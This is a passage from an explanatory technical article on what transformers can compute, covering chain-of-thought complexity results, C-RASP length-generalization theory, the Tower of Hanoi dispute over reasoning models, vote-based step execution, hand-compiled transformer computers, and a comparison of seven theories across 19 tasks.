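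3. The symbol under the head is whatever the machine last wrote in that cell, or the input symbol if it has written nothing there. One attention head finds it by favouring steps with the same head position and, among those, the latest.

The feed-forward network then applies the table, which has the same size for every input.

### How many written steps are enough

Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers are Turing-complete if they take their own outputs as input. In 2024 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing a number of tokens roughly proportional to $t$. Conversely, an ordinary program can simulate each pass of the transformer in polynomial time. The problems a fixed-size transformer can solve by writing a polynomial number of tokens are therefore exactly those in P.

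Zhiyuan Li and co-authors proved a similar result for circuits, also in 2024. A transformer can evaluate a circuit of $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens, one for each gate's value, and computing each value from the earlier gates that feed into that gate. The position code has to contain the circuit's wiring, and the width grows with $\log n$, so this construction does not give one fixed-size network for all input lengths.

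Writing only logarithmically many intermediate tokens does not take a transformer beyond TC0. Suppose a network with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens writes $c\log_2 n$ of them before it answers. There are only $V^{c \log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2 V}$ possible texts, which is polynomial in $n$, so a constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size can check all of them in parallel. It keeps the text in which every token is the one the network would have written, and computes the answer from that text.

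| Tokens written before the answer | What fixed-size transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $n$ | Among others, every problem a finite automaton can solve |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that any algorithm can compute |

Composing permutations of five objects therefore takes more than $c\log_2 n$ tokens for every constant $c$, unless TC0 equals NC1. Writing the current order after each permutation takes a number of tokens proportional to $n$, but nobody has shown that this is the minimum for ordinary attention. For hard attention, Alireza Amiri and co-authors proved lower bounds in 2025 that don't rely on an unproven conjecture and match the known methods up to logarithmic factors. Their bound for parity shows that the written steps can't be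 much shorter than the input.

All of these results assume that the network can attend to the whole text. If a model can attend to only the last 128,000 tokens, there are finitely many texts that can fill this window, so the model is a finite automaton, though an enormous one. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved in 2025 that a transformer with constant weights and precision is Turing-complete if its window grows as long as the problem requires.

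### Why longer inputs remain a problem

None of these theorems shows that training finds the simulation, or that a network trained on short texts continues correctly on long ones. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied the second question with C-RASP, the programming language of prefix counts. They let a C-RASP program choose each next token, as a transformer does, and asked which problems such programs can solve.

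With a finite vocabulary, the program can solve only problems in TC0, however much text it writes. Suppose that Alice has the input and Bob has to write the text. Every count the program uses is a count over the input plus a count over the text written so far. Bob can compute the second count himself, so Alice only needs to send him the counts at the last few positions of the input, each at most about $\log_2 n$ bits long. Bob's entire text, and hence his answer, depends only on this short message. A threshold circuit can compute the counts in constant depth and look up the answer in a table with one entry for each of the polynomially many possible messages.

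The same limit applies to copying, and the proof needs no conjecture. There are about $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits. A program that uses two counts, each from 0 to 100, gives Bob at most 10,201 different messages, so he must write the same text for many different strings. A program with a few more counts still fails on long enough strings, because the number of strings grows exponentially with length and the number of messages only polynomially.

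The simulation of a Turing machine cannot be written as a C-RASP program because of the third item in the list above. To find the last symbol written in a cell, the network compares the head's current position with its positions at earlier steps. These positions are counts, and a C-RASP program cannot compare counts taken at two different places. For the same reason, it cannot match two types of brackets.

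Kraus and colleagues combine this with the idealized learner that Xinting Huang and co-authors defined in 2025. If a problem is outside TC0, then for infinitely many training lengths the learner's network gives a wrong answer on some longer input, even if the training data contain every intermediate step. The result covers transformers with a learned vector for each position or no position code, and Kraus and colleagues expect it to hold for rotary codes too. For composing permutations or evaluating logical formulas, it still depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. Because the learner is idealized, the result explains failures of real training but doesn't prove that they must happen.

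### Addresses and change logs

Two changes to the text format remove the obstacle. The first gives every cell of the tape its own address token, which Kraus and colleagues call a signpost. The input 1101 becomes 1 ⟨1⟩ 1 ⟨2⟩ 0 ⟨3⟩ 1 ⟨4⟩, where ⟨3⟩ is a single token. The network can then find what happened in cell 3 by matching the token ⟨3⟩ instead of comparing counts.

The same address can occur many times, and picking the latest occurrence is itself hard to carry over to longer texts. The other change is therefore to record how a cell changed instead of what it now contains. If cell 3 began as 0 and its log contains the entries 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, the network computes a balance for each symbol:

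- For 1, the balance is 0 at the start, plus 2 changes into 1, minus 1 change out of it, which gives 1.
- For 0, the balance is 1 at the start, plus 1 change into 0, minus 2 changes out of it, which gives 0.

The symbol with balance 1 is the current content, and the order of the log entries no longer matters. Each step of the Turing machine takes four tokens (the state, the address, a separator and the change), so a run of $N$ steps takes about $4N$ tokens plus the output. Kraus and colleagues prove that such a text can simulate any Turing machine and that the idealized learner extends it correctly to longer inputs.

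But the vocabulary must grow with the input, so the network that regains universal computation no longer has a fixed size. Writing the addresses in digits would not satisfy the theorem either, because its matching operation compares a fixed number of tokens, and a fixed number of digits gives finitely many addresses. Kraus and colleagues reply that every real model has a limited window, and that half as many signposts as the window has positions would be enough.

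Parity needs only the change log. The usual text gives the parity after every bit, which for 1101 is odd, even, even, odd. To write the third entry, the network must find the third bit, and that becomes harder as the string grows. The format of Kraus and colleagues starts with E, for even, and adds an entry only for each 1:

| Entries written so far | Ones in 1101 | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | E |
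| 1 | 3 | O |
| 2 | 3 | E |
| 3 | 3 | O |
| 4 | 3 | Separator |

The network alternates between E and O until it has written one more entry than there are ones, then copies the last entry, O, as its answer. At each step, it compares these two counts and never has to locate a particular bit.

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with six layers and 25 million weights on inputs of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. On parity, the change log worked up to twice the training length, while the usual format failed. On swaps of five objects, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the change log improved accuracy further. Signposts also helped the networks evaluate logical formulas.

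These results somewhat overstate typical performance, because Kraus and colleagues report the best three runs for each format and picked them with validation data that included inputs longer than those in training. When the training swap lists had up to 50 commands, only one run generalized to longer lists, and the researchers suspect that the networks needed more training. Success at twice the training length also doesn't show that a network works at every length.

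The same formats helped three pretrained models, with 7, 24 and 70 billion weights. Given five worked examples, the models did better with numbered steps on swaps and formulas, and the gain tended to grow with problem length. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any steps. They were more accurate when each reassignment carried a comment such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". Writing such a comment requires tracking the variable first, so this test shows that the format is easy to read but not that models can produce it.

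### Tower of Hanoi

Tower of Hanoi became the best-known test of whether language models can carry out a long written procedure. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The task is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one.

The recursive algorithm for $n$ disks moves the top $n-1$ disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target, and then moves the $n-1$ disks on top of it. It therefore takes $M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1$ moves, with $M(1) = 1$, which gives $M(n) = 2^n-1$. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk cannot move until all the others are on the spare peg.

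The disk for move $m$ can also be found without recursion. Its number is the position, counted from the right, of the rightmost 1 in the binary form of $m$, with disk 1 the smallest.

| Move | In binary | Disk | From peg | To peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 010 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 011 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 111 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

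In the Tower of Hanoi, each disk always moves around the three pegs in the same direction, so any single move is easy to work out from its number in the sequence. The hard part is writing out the whole list of moves, which doubles in length with each added disk.

### The dispute over reasoning models

In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this and three other puzzles to models that reason in text before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move. Claude solved five disks almost every time. At seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse, and with more disks it fell to zero. Beyond that point the models also wrote less before answering, although most were far from their length limit.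 Putting the algorithm into the prompt made almost no difference.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, attributed the collapse to the design of the test. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full list of moves for at most 12 disks. Some models stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to avoid a long answer. In another puzzle, River Crossing, the instances with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three had no solution, but the models still received a zero on them.

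Shojaee and colleagues at Apple accepted part of this criticism. In a revised version of their paper, they dropped the Hanoi instances with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing instances with six or more pairs. They also replied that models mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

The length limit does not explain the Tower of Hanoi results. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes before the limit and suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have. But the simulator found wrong moves, not just missing ones. The first mistake came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the task with up to eight disks and found no answers that were cut off.

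A sudden collapse is also weaker evidence against a model than it looks. If each move is right with probability $p$, the whole list is right with probability $p^{2^n-1}$:

| Disks | Moves | One error in 1,000 moves | One error in 10,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 4% |

A model that follows the right rule with rare slips would go from mostly right to almost always wrong when the puzzle grows by a few disks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, which tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles in 2026, reports such collapses. It takes them as a sign of brittle heuristics, arguing that genuine algorithmic reasoning would degrade gradually. But the paper also derives a sharp collapse from the formula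 above.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the explanation that models fail because of slips. Its test gives the model the binary rule and asks for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks numbered in random order so that a memorized solution is useless. Accuracy follows the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

A constant error rate does not explain all the results. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with 12, whereas a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same move in both cases. They also turned off random token sampling in DeepSeek-R1, and its performance still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but a network without any randomness can still make scattered errors.

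### A million moves without a mistake

If errors accumulate over a long text, a program can instead make a new call to the model for every move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. Each call contained the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew.

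The program asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and a single wrong one has probability $1-p$, the right one gets $k$ votes ahead first with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With $p = 0.999$, a million-move list produced without voting would almost certainly contain an error. With a required lead of $k = 3$, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The program also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers tended to contain the same mistakes. The run finished without an error.

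Voting corrects small errors here, as rounding does in the networks that add or compute parity, and like rounding it fails when the errors are too large. If the right answer has a probability of only 40%, requiring a lead of three votes selects it 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it only 2% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of $n$ pieces must change places in $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. On Checkers Jumping, its error rate was near zero at most steps but above 50% at a few. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, also had such steps, and the steps with high error rates differed from model to model.

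Their remedy is to have the model predict eight moves ahead instead of one whenever its answers disagree, and to take the vote over several such predictions. With 17 pieces on each side, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 80% of runs this way and in none with single-move voting. In these systems, an ordinary program runs the loop, stores the state and counts the votes, while the network supplies only the steps.

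### Transformers built as computers

A programmer can avoid the errors of a learned step by setting the weights by hand. Angeliki Giannou and co-authors showed in 2023 that a transformer with ten layers can execute a computer's instructions if its output is fed back in as input after every pass. They used a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is not positive. This instruction is enough to write any program.

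Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, extended the design to 22 instructions in eight layers. The network's input is a table with 1,024 columns. Some hold the program, some hold data, and a few serve as workspace. Every bit is stored as 1 or −1. One pass through the layers executes one instruction, and the updated table is the input to the next pass. Adding the number in cell $c$ to the number in cell $b$ goes like this:

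1. The first layer finds the column whose position matches the program counter and copies the instruction from it.
2. The second layer fetches both numbers and reverses the sign of $c$.
3. The third layer rounds both numbers to exact bits. For some other instructions, it also follows an address stored in memory.
4. The fourth layer computes $b - (-c)$ with six ReLU units for each bit.
5. The fifth layer writes the result into cell $b$.
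6. The sixth and seventh layers work out which instruction comes next.
7. The eighth layer rounds every stored bit that is within 0.1 of 1 or −1.

All 22 instructions use the same subtraction and differ only in the preparation. Copying a number, for instance, means subtracting zero from it. Turkcan proved that the subtraction is exact and checked it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The rounding prevents errors from building up from one instruction to the next.

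A compiler translates programs written in a subset of C into instructions for the network. A backtracking Sudoku solver compiles to 284 instructions, and the same weights also run a sorting program or a small video game. The network has 4.7 million weights, of which 99.9% are zero. It passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests, and the compiled programs gave the same results as on a conventional interpreter. Each instruction takes about 10 milliseconds on a graphics card, which is millions of times slower than on an ordinary processor.

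Loom's memory is part of its fixed-size table. The standard version has 64 data cells of 8 bits, so it is a finite automaton and cannot run every program on every input. Doubling the number of columns adds nine rows to the table and requires recompiling the programs, but the number of layers stays at eight.

Christos Tzamos described a different design in a March 2026 blog post for the company Percepta. According to Turkcan, it is a seven-layer transformer that interprets WebAssembly, a low-level code that web browsers run. The program is part of the input text, and the network writes a record of the execution, as in the simulation of a Turing machine. This record has no built-in length limit.

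Looking things up in a record normally takes longer as the record grows. Percepta's attention heads avoid this by using vectors of only two numbers, which are points in a plane. The point with the highest score for a given query always lies on the outer boundary of the set, so a binary search along that boundary can find it. With a million entries, each lookup takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million.

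### Handing the work to a program

Few people would use such a network to run an ordinary program, since a conventional processor is faster and offers better guarantees. A language model can instead write the program and have an interpreter run it. As part of the dispute over Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen asked several models to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 almost always succeeded in a small number of trials, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

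The difference arises because a longer output has more chances for error. The full list of 32,767 moves takes about 330,000 tokens. If each token is right with probability 0.9999, the chance of a perfect list is less than one in a hundred trillion, while a 5,000-token text has a 61% chance of having no errors. The function is also the same length for 15 disks as for 50, and if it is correct, it works for any number of disks.

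Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on purpose. They compare a model with a student who must integrate by hand in an exam, where a correct answer from a computer would not show whether the student can integrate. This is reasonable if the test is meant to measure what the model can carry out unaided. Their results are then compatible with Lawsen's, because the models could state the algorithm but could not execute it reliably for hundreds of steps. With an interpreter, the network chooses the program and the interpreter executes it exactly.

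That choice can be wrong, and the interpreter will still run the wrong program exactly as written. For Tower of Hanoi, a simulator can check every move. For other problems, the check can be a formal proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of rules, and it rejects the proof if any step does not.

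A proof that passes this check is valid even if the network that wrote it is unreliable. A network that made one mistake in every 10,000 lines would make about 100 in a proof of a million lines, and any one of them could invalidate the proof. If one does, the checker rejects the proof and the network has to try again. Readers need to trust only Lean's core and the translation of the problem into Lean, and the translation is usually much shorter than the proof.

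An exact algorithm can also search for proofs. It lists all possible texts in order of length, runs the checker on each and stops at the first valid proof. This finds a proof of every statement that has one, but even for texts of a few hundred characters, there are far more candidates than any computer could check. A network tries only the candidates it rates as likely. Its search is not guaranteed to succeed, but it can find proofs much longer than a few hundred characters.

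## Seven theories tested on the same tasks

Most theorems about transformers come with experiments on the task that suits them, which makes it hard to compare theories that disagree. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to connect such theorems with the behaviour of trained models. In October 2026, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, worked out what seven theories imply for the same 19 tasks and then ran networks on all of them. The theories are:

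- Star-free languages, which a finite automaton can recognize without counting modulo any number. Andy Yang and co-authors proved in 2024 that causal transformers with hard attention and no position codes recognize exactly these.
- AC0, a ceiling on hard attention when every position can attend to the whole input.
- TC0, the corresponding ceiling on softmax attention.
- C-RASP, under which a task is easy if one program of prefix counts solves it at every length.
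- Massively parallel computation, the model of computers exchanging messages to which Sanford and colleagues compared transformers, limited here to a constant number of rounds.
- Bounded-attention prefix oracles. Cut the input in two at any point. The answer must follow from the second part, a fixed number of bits that summarize the first part, and a fixed number of symbols picked out of it.
- Sensitivity, under which a task is hard to learn if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length.

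Altabaa and colleagues call a task easy under a theory if it lies within that theory's model, and hard otherwise. "Easy" is therefore a stronger result under some theories than others. A C-RASP program shows how to build a transformer that does the task, whereas "easy" under TC0 means only that the upper bound doesn't rule the task out. Nobody has proved a formal link between prefix oracles and transformers. Sensitivity applies only to functions of random bits, so it covers nine of the 19 tasks.

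### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained a causal transformer with four layers, width 256 and rotary position codes on one task and one input size (from 8 to 256) at a time. They used 256 to 65,536 training examples and five random seeds for each combination. In the second, they tested length generalization by training networks on sizes 8 to 32 and evaluating them on sizes up to 256, using three network sizes with nine position codes each. In the third, they prompted five pretrained models (GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with three worked examples and inputs of size 8 to 128. They turned reasoning off because all seven theories concern a single pass.

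In $k$-hop lookup, the network starts at the last symbol of a sequence and makes $k$ hops. Each hop finds the latest earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol right after it. In the sequence a c b a d b, the first hop goes from the last b back to the first b and lands on the a after it, so the one-hop answer is a. The second hop goes from that a back to the first a and lands on c, which is the two-hop answer. Language models use one-hop lookup to continue a phrase that occurred earlier in the text.

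The table shows the predictions for ten tasks (E for easy, H for hard) and the outcomes of the three experiments. "Parallel" stands for massively parallel computation and "oracles" for prefix oracles.

| Task | Star-free | AC0 | TC0 | C-RASP | Parallel | Oracles | Sensitivity | Same size | Longer | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | H | H | E | E | E | H | E | E | E | H |
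| Parity | H | H | E | H | E | E | H | H | H | H |
| Binary addition | H | E | E | H | E | H | E | H | H | H |
| Brackets, one type, any depth | H | H | E | E | E | H | – | H | E | H |
| Brackets, two types, limited depth | E | E | E | E | E | E | – | E | H | H |
| Brackets, two types, any depth | H | H | E | H | E | H | – | H | H | H |
| One-hop lookup | E | E | E | H | E | E | – | E | E | H |
| Two-hop lookup | E | E | E | H | E | E | – | H | H | H |
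| Is this edge in the graph? | H | E | E | H | E | E | – | H | H | E |
| Reachability, one-way edges | H | H | H | H | H | H | – | H | H | H |

No theory matches every outcome. The next table counts each theory's correct predictions over all tasks. For comparison, the last row gives the count for simply labeling every task hard, a baseline that Altabaa and colleagues do not include.

| Theory | Same size (of 19) | Longer inputs (of 16) | Pretrained models (of 17) |
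|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Prefix oracles | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Parallel computation | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Every task is hard | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP is clearly better than this rule for networks trained from scratch. For pretrained models, the rule beats all seven theories, because the models passed only two tasks.

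"Hard" predictions were right more often than "easy" ones. In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right, against 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Part of the difference arises because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out hard, which favours "hard" predictions. The rest arises because an "easy" prediction usually rests on a hand-made construction or on a ceiling, and neither shows that training finds the weights.

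### Right answers for the wrong reason

Parity shows that a theory can predict a failure without explaining it. Trained on 65,536 eight-bit examples, the networks reached only 49.7% to 59.1% accuracy on the training data. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so each occurred about 256 times in the training set. The construction of Kratsios and colleagues gives a lookup table for all 256 with about 1,300 weights, and each network had about three million.

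Altabaa and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to optimization. Star-free languages, AC0 and C-RASP all give the right prediction for parity, but they attribute the failure to limits on what the network can represent. Sensitivity probably comes closest to the cause, because it concerns how narrow the solutions are in weight space. The failure also depends on the training setup, since Hahn and Rofin had successful runs on 25-bit strings.

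Deciding whether a given edge is in a graph also turned out to be a learning problem. The small networks failed when trained only on the final answer. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list of edges and labelled every edge as matching or not. With both changes, the network passed at every size except 128, where the best seed reached 87%.

### Looking things up by content

C-RASP fails differently because it can move information between positions only by counting, whereas a softmax head can compare a query with the contents of every earlier position and copy from the best match. Altabaa and colleagues prove that this makes an exponential difference in size.

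Their task is a lookup in a small database. Each key is a list of $m$ entries, which are all 1 or −1. The input contains all $L = 2^m$ possible keys, each with a value of 1 or −1, and ends with one key whose value the network must report. A single attention head of width $m+2$ can do this, while a C-RASP program needs at least

$$\frac{L}{\log_2(L+1)}$$

counts. For $m = 10$, that is a width of 12 against at least 103 counts. For $m = 20$, it is 22 against more than 52,000.

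The lower bound follows from counting the possible databases. When a program reaches the query, its $s$ counts hold everything it retains about the database. Each count is between 0 and $L$, so there are at most $(L+1)^s$ combinations. There are $2^L$ databases, and any two differ in the value of some key, so each needs its own combination. Hence $(L+1)^s \ge 2^L$.

The attention head scores each key by its inner product with the query, multiplied by $\tfrac12\ln(3m)$. A key's weight is therefore divided by $3m$ for each entry in which it differs from the query. For $m=10$, the ten keys that differ in one entry each have 1/30 of the matching key's weight, and the 45 that differ in two each have 1/900. All the wrong keys together have 39% of the matching key's weight, so the weighted sum of the values always has the right sign.

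Andy Yang and David Chiang proved earlier that C-RASP can express everything a transformer without position codes can compute at fixed precision. However, the C-RASP program may have to be exponentially larger than the network.

Trained networks showed the same gap. With databases of 4 to 64 entries, softmax attention reached 100% accuracy in every run, even in a network with one layer and width $m+2$. Networks that could only average uniformly fell to about 55% at 64 entries, where guessing gives 50%. The lower bound does not fully explain this drop, because a C-RASP program for 64 entries needs at most 64 counts, and the larger of these networks had four layers and a width of 256. Altabaa and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty in training may have contributed.

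The trained networks contradicted the prediction that one-hop lookup is hard for C-RASP. That prediction rests on a separate proof that does not quite match the experiment. For $k$ hops, the proof needs an alphabet of at least $k+3$ symbols. The tests used four, which is enough for one hop but not for two or three. Even for one hop, the proof relies on strings in which a symbol occurs twice in a row, which never happens in the test strings.

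### Pretrained models fail on other tasks

Without reasoning, the pretrained models reliably solved only two kinds of task at size 128: checking whether all bits are 1 and finding an edge in a list. They failed at majority and at reporting the symbol at a given position, both of which the small networks learned at every size. The small networks failed to find an edge in a list until they were trained with denser labels.

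The two groups faced slightly different problems, which may explain part of this. In the position task, a small network received each address as its own token and could learn which position it belongs to. A pretrained model read a number such as 87 and had to locate that position in a row of letters, which requires some form of counting.

With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most task settings up to size 128, except for brackets, binary addition and one setting in which it had to combine the bits at three given positions. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the bracket failures come from the answer format, which required a list of all permitted next symbols after every prefix. On binary addition, GPT-5 ran out of tokens in 3% to 25% of its responses, depending on the input format, but leaving these out would not have changed any grade.

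### What a pass or a failure establishes

The pass mark was 90% normalized accuracy, $(a-b)/(1-b)$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A network could therefore pass while falling well short of exact computation. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, 95% actual accuracy was enough, or one error in 20 inputs. In the majority test, about 5% of random 256-bit strings have exactly as many ones as zeros, so a network that guessed on all of these and was right on the rest would be 97.5% accurate and would pass.

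A task also passed at a given size if just one run succeeded, out of 25 runs in the first experiment and 135 in the second. The best run can differ greatly from the typical one. In one setting of *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026), which trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500, the mean accuracy was 59% and the best run reached 97%. Taking the best run is a reasonable way to test whether training can ever find a solution, but it does not show that training usually does.

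Failures are not conclusive either, because every run in the first experiment stopped after 2,048 training steps. The small networks failed at reachability even with eight vertices. The six theories that cover this task concern graphs of growing size and do not imply failure at eight vertices, though Altabaa and colleagues count the result as agreement with all six. Saparov and colleagues' network, which had far more training, searched much larger graphs almost perfectly.

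Results on brackets of one type depended heavily on the setup. Networks trained directly on strings of 128 or 256 pairs failed, but a network half as wide, trained on at most 32 pairs, was accurate enough to pass at all sizes up to 256. It had no position code, while the networks in the first experiment had rotary codes. Only one of the 27 configurations produced a successful network, and only with one of five seeds.

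### Position codes and longer inputs

No position code in the second experiment worked for every task. Sine-wave codes worked for looking up one of the first 20 positions, and codes based on relative distance worked for one-hop lookup. Only networks without a position code succeeded on brackets of one type. None of the seven theories accounts for this pattern.

C-RASP had done better in an earlier test that took position codes into account. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) paired plain C-RASP with networks that have no position code, and a version that can also use periodic and nearby positions with networks that learn a vector for each position. Plain C-RASP cannot express a task as simple as checking that a string of a's has even length, but a program that can tell odd positions from even ones can.

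Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They found programs for 13 of 17 languages that finite automata can recognize, and proved that none exist for the other four. The networks generalized to the longer strings on the 13 languages and failed on the four. One of the four consists of strings whose last symbol other than e is a b, which an automaton with two states can recognize. The results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose training settings that worked on lengths up to 100. They also tested up to three times the training length, while Altabaa and colleagues tested up to eight times. Their theory does not cover the relative codes that succeeded at one-hop lookup.

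Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, turned this into a procedure that decides, for any finite automaton, whether a C-RASP program exists for its language. The procedure distinguishes between languages that look alike, such as strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa and strings built from ab and aabb. Trained transformers generalize to longer strings very differently on these two languages. In their experiments, the procedure predicted length generalization better than any earlier classification.

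C-RASP gives a yes-or-no answer for each task. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, instead study the share of all weight settings that solves a task exactly at length $n$, and how fast this share shrinks as $n$ grows. They analysed one-layer networks whose attention scores are multiplied by $\log n$, then trained such networks on lengths up to 51 and tested them at about ten times that length.

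| Task | Share of exact weight settings | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | Constant | 100% |
| Majority | Proportional to $1/(n\log n)$ | 83% |
| Bit at a given position | Proportional to $1/n^3$ | 60% |
| Bit at a given position, modified network | Proportional to $1/n$ | 85% |
| Parity | Zero once $n$ is large enough | Not tested |

The third row has a concrete cause. To report the bit at position $k$, the attention score must be highest exactly at $k$, for every $k$. In this network, the score at position $k+\Delta$ differs from the score at $k$ by

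$$\Delta\,(2\chi k^2 + \ell k + \varphi) + \Delta^2(\chi k + \delta)$$

where $\chi$, $\ell$, $\varphi$ and $\delta$ are combinations of the weights. The first bracket should be zero, so that the peak stays at $k$, and the second should be negative. But an error in $\chi$ is multiplied by $k^2$, so it does 100 times as much harm at position 510 as at position 51. Weights that are accurate enough for every training length can therefore miss the right position on longer inputs. Zhu and Chiang changed the network so that this term no longer grows, which raised the accuracy from 60% to 85%.

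The measure does not rank every case correctly. Adding sine-wave codes to the majority network made the share shrink faster, at $1/(n^3\log n)$, but the trained networks did slightly better (87.5%).

Other work explains why certain position codes carry over to longer inputs. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) studies a task in which a head must select a position. With rotary codes, the head learns a rule that depends only on distance and applies unchanged to longer inputs, while with absolute codes the rule is tied to the training range. Accuracy still declines with length, because the growing number of other positions dilutes the attention on the right one. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes rotary codes as working like a lookup at a fixed distance back and notes that they may harm length generalization. The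 two accounts are compatible, since a rule about distance helps only if the task depends on distance. Chang and Bisk's mixed results with rotary codes on counting tasks fit this explanation.

*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) predicts how well a single attention head will generalize to longer inputs, without training it on the task. The method fits the head's position scores to the desired pattern, such as attending to the previous symbol, at one length. It then computes the same scores for a longer input and measures how many of the new positions still attend to the right place. Because the method considers only position, it misses solutions based on content. On one lookup task, the head generalized to longer inputs by matching content in the cases where the positional measure was zero.

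Changing how positions are numbered in training can also help. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, use randomly drawn continuous values instead of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Longer inputs then have position numbers of a familiar kind, and the networks did better on lengths beyond those in training. The method works with both sine-wave and rotary codes. It removes unfamiliar position numbers as a cause of failure, but it cannot supply a C-RASP program where none exists or widen the narrow set of weights that solves parity.
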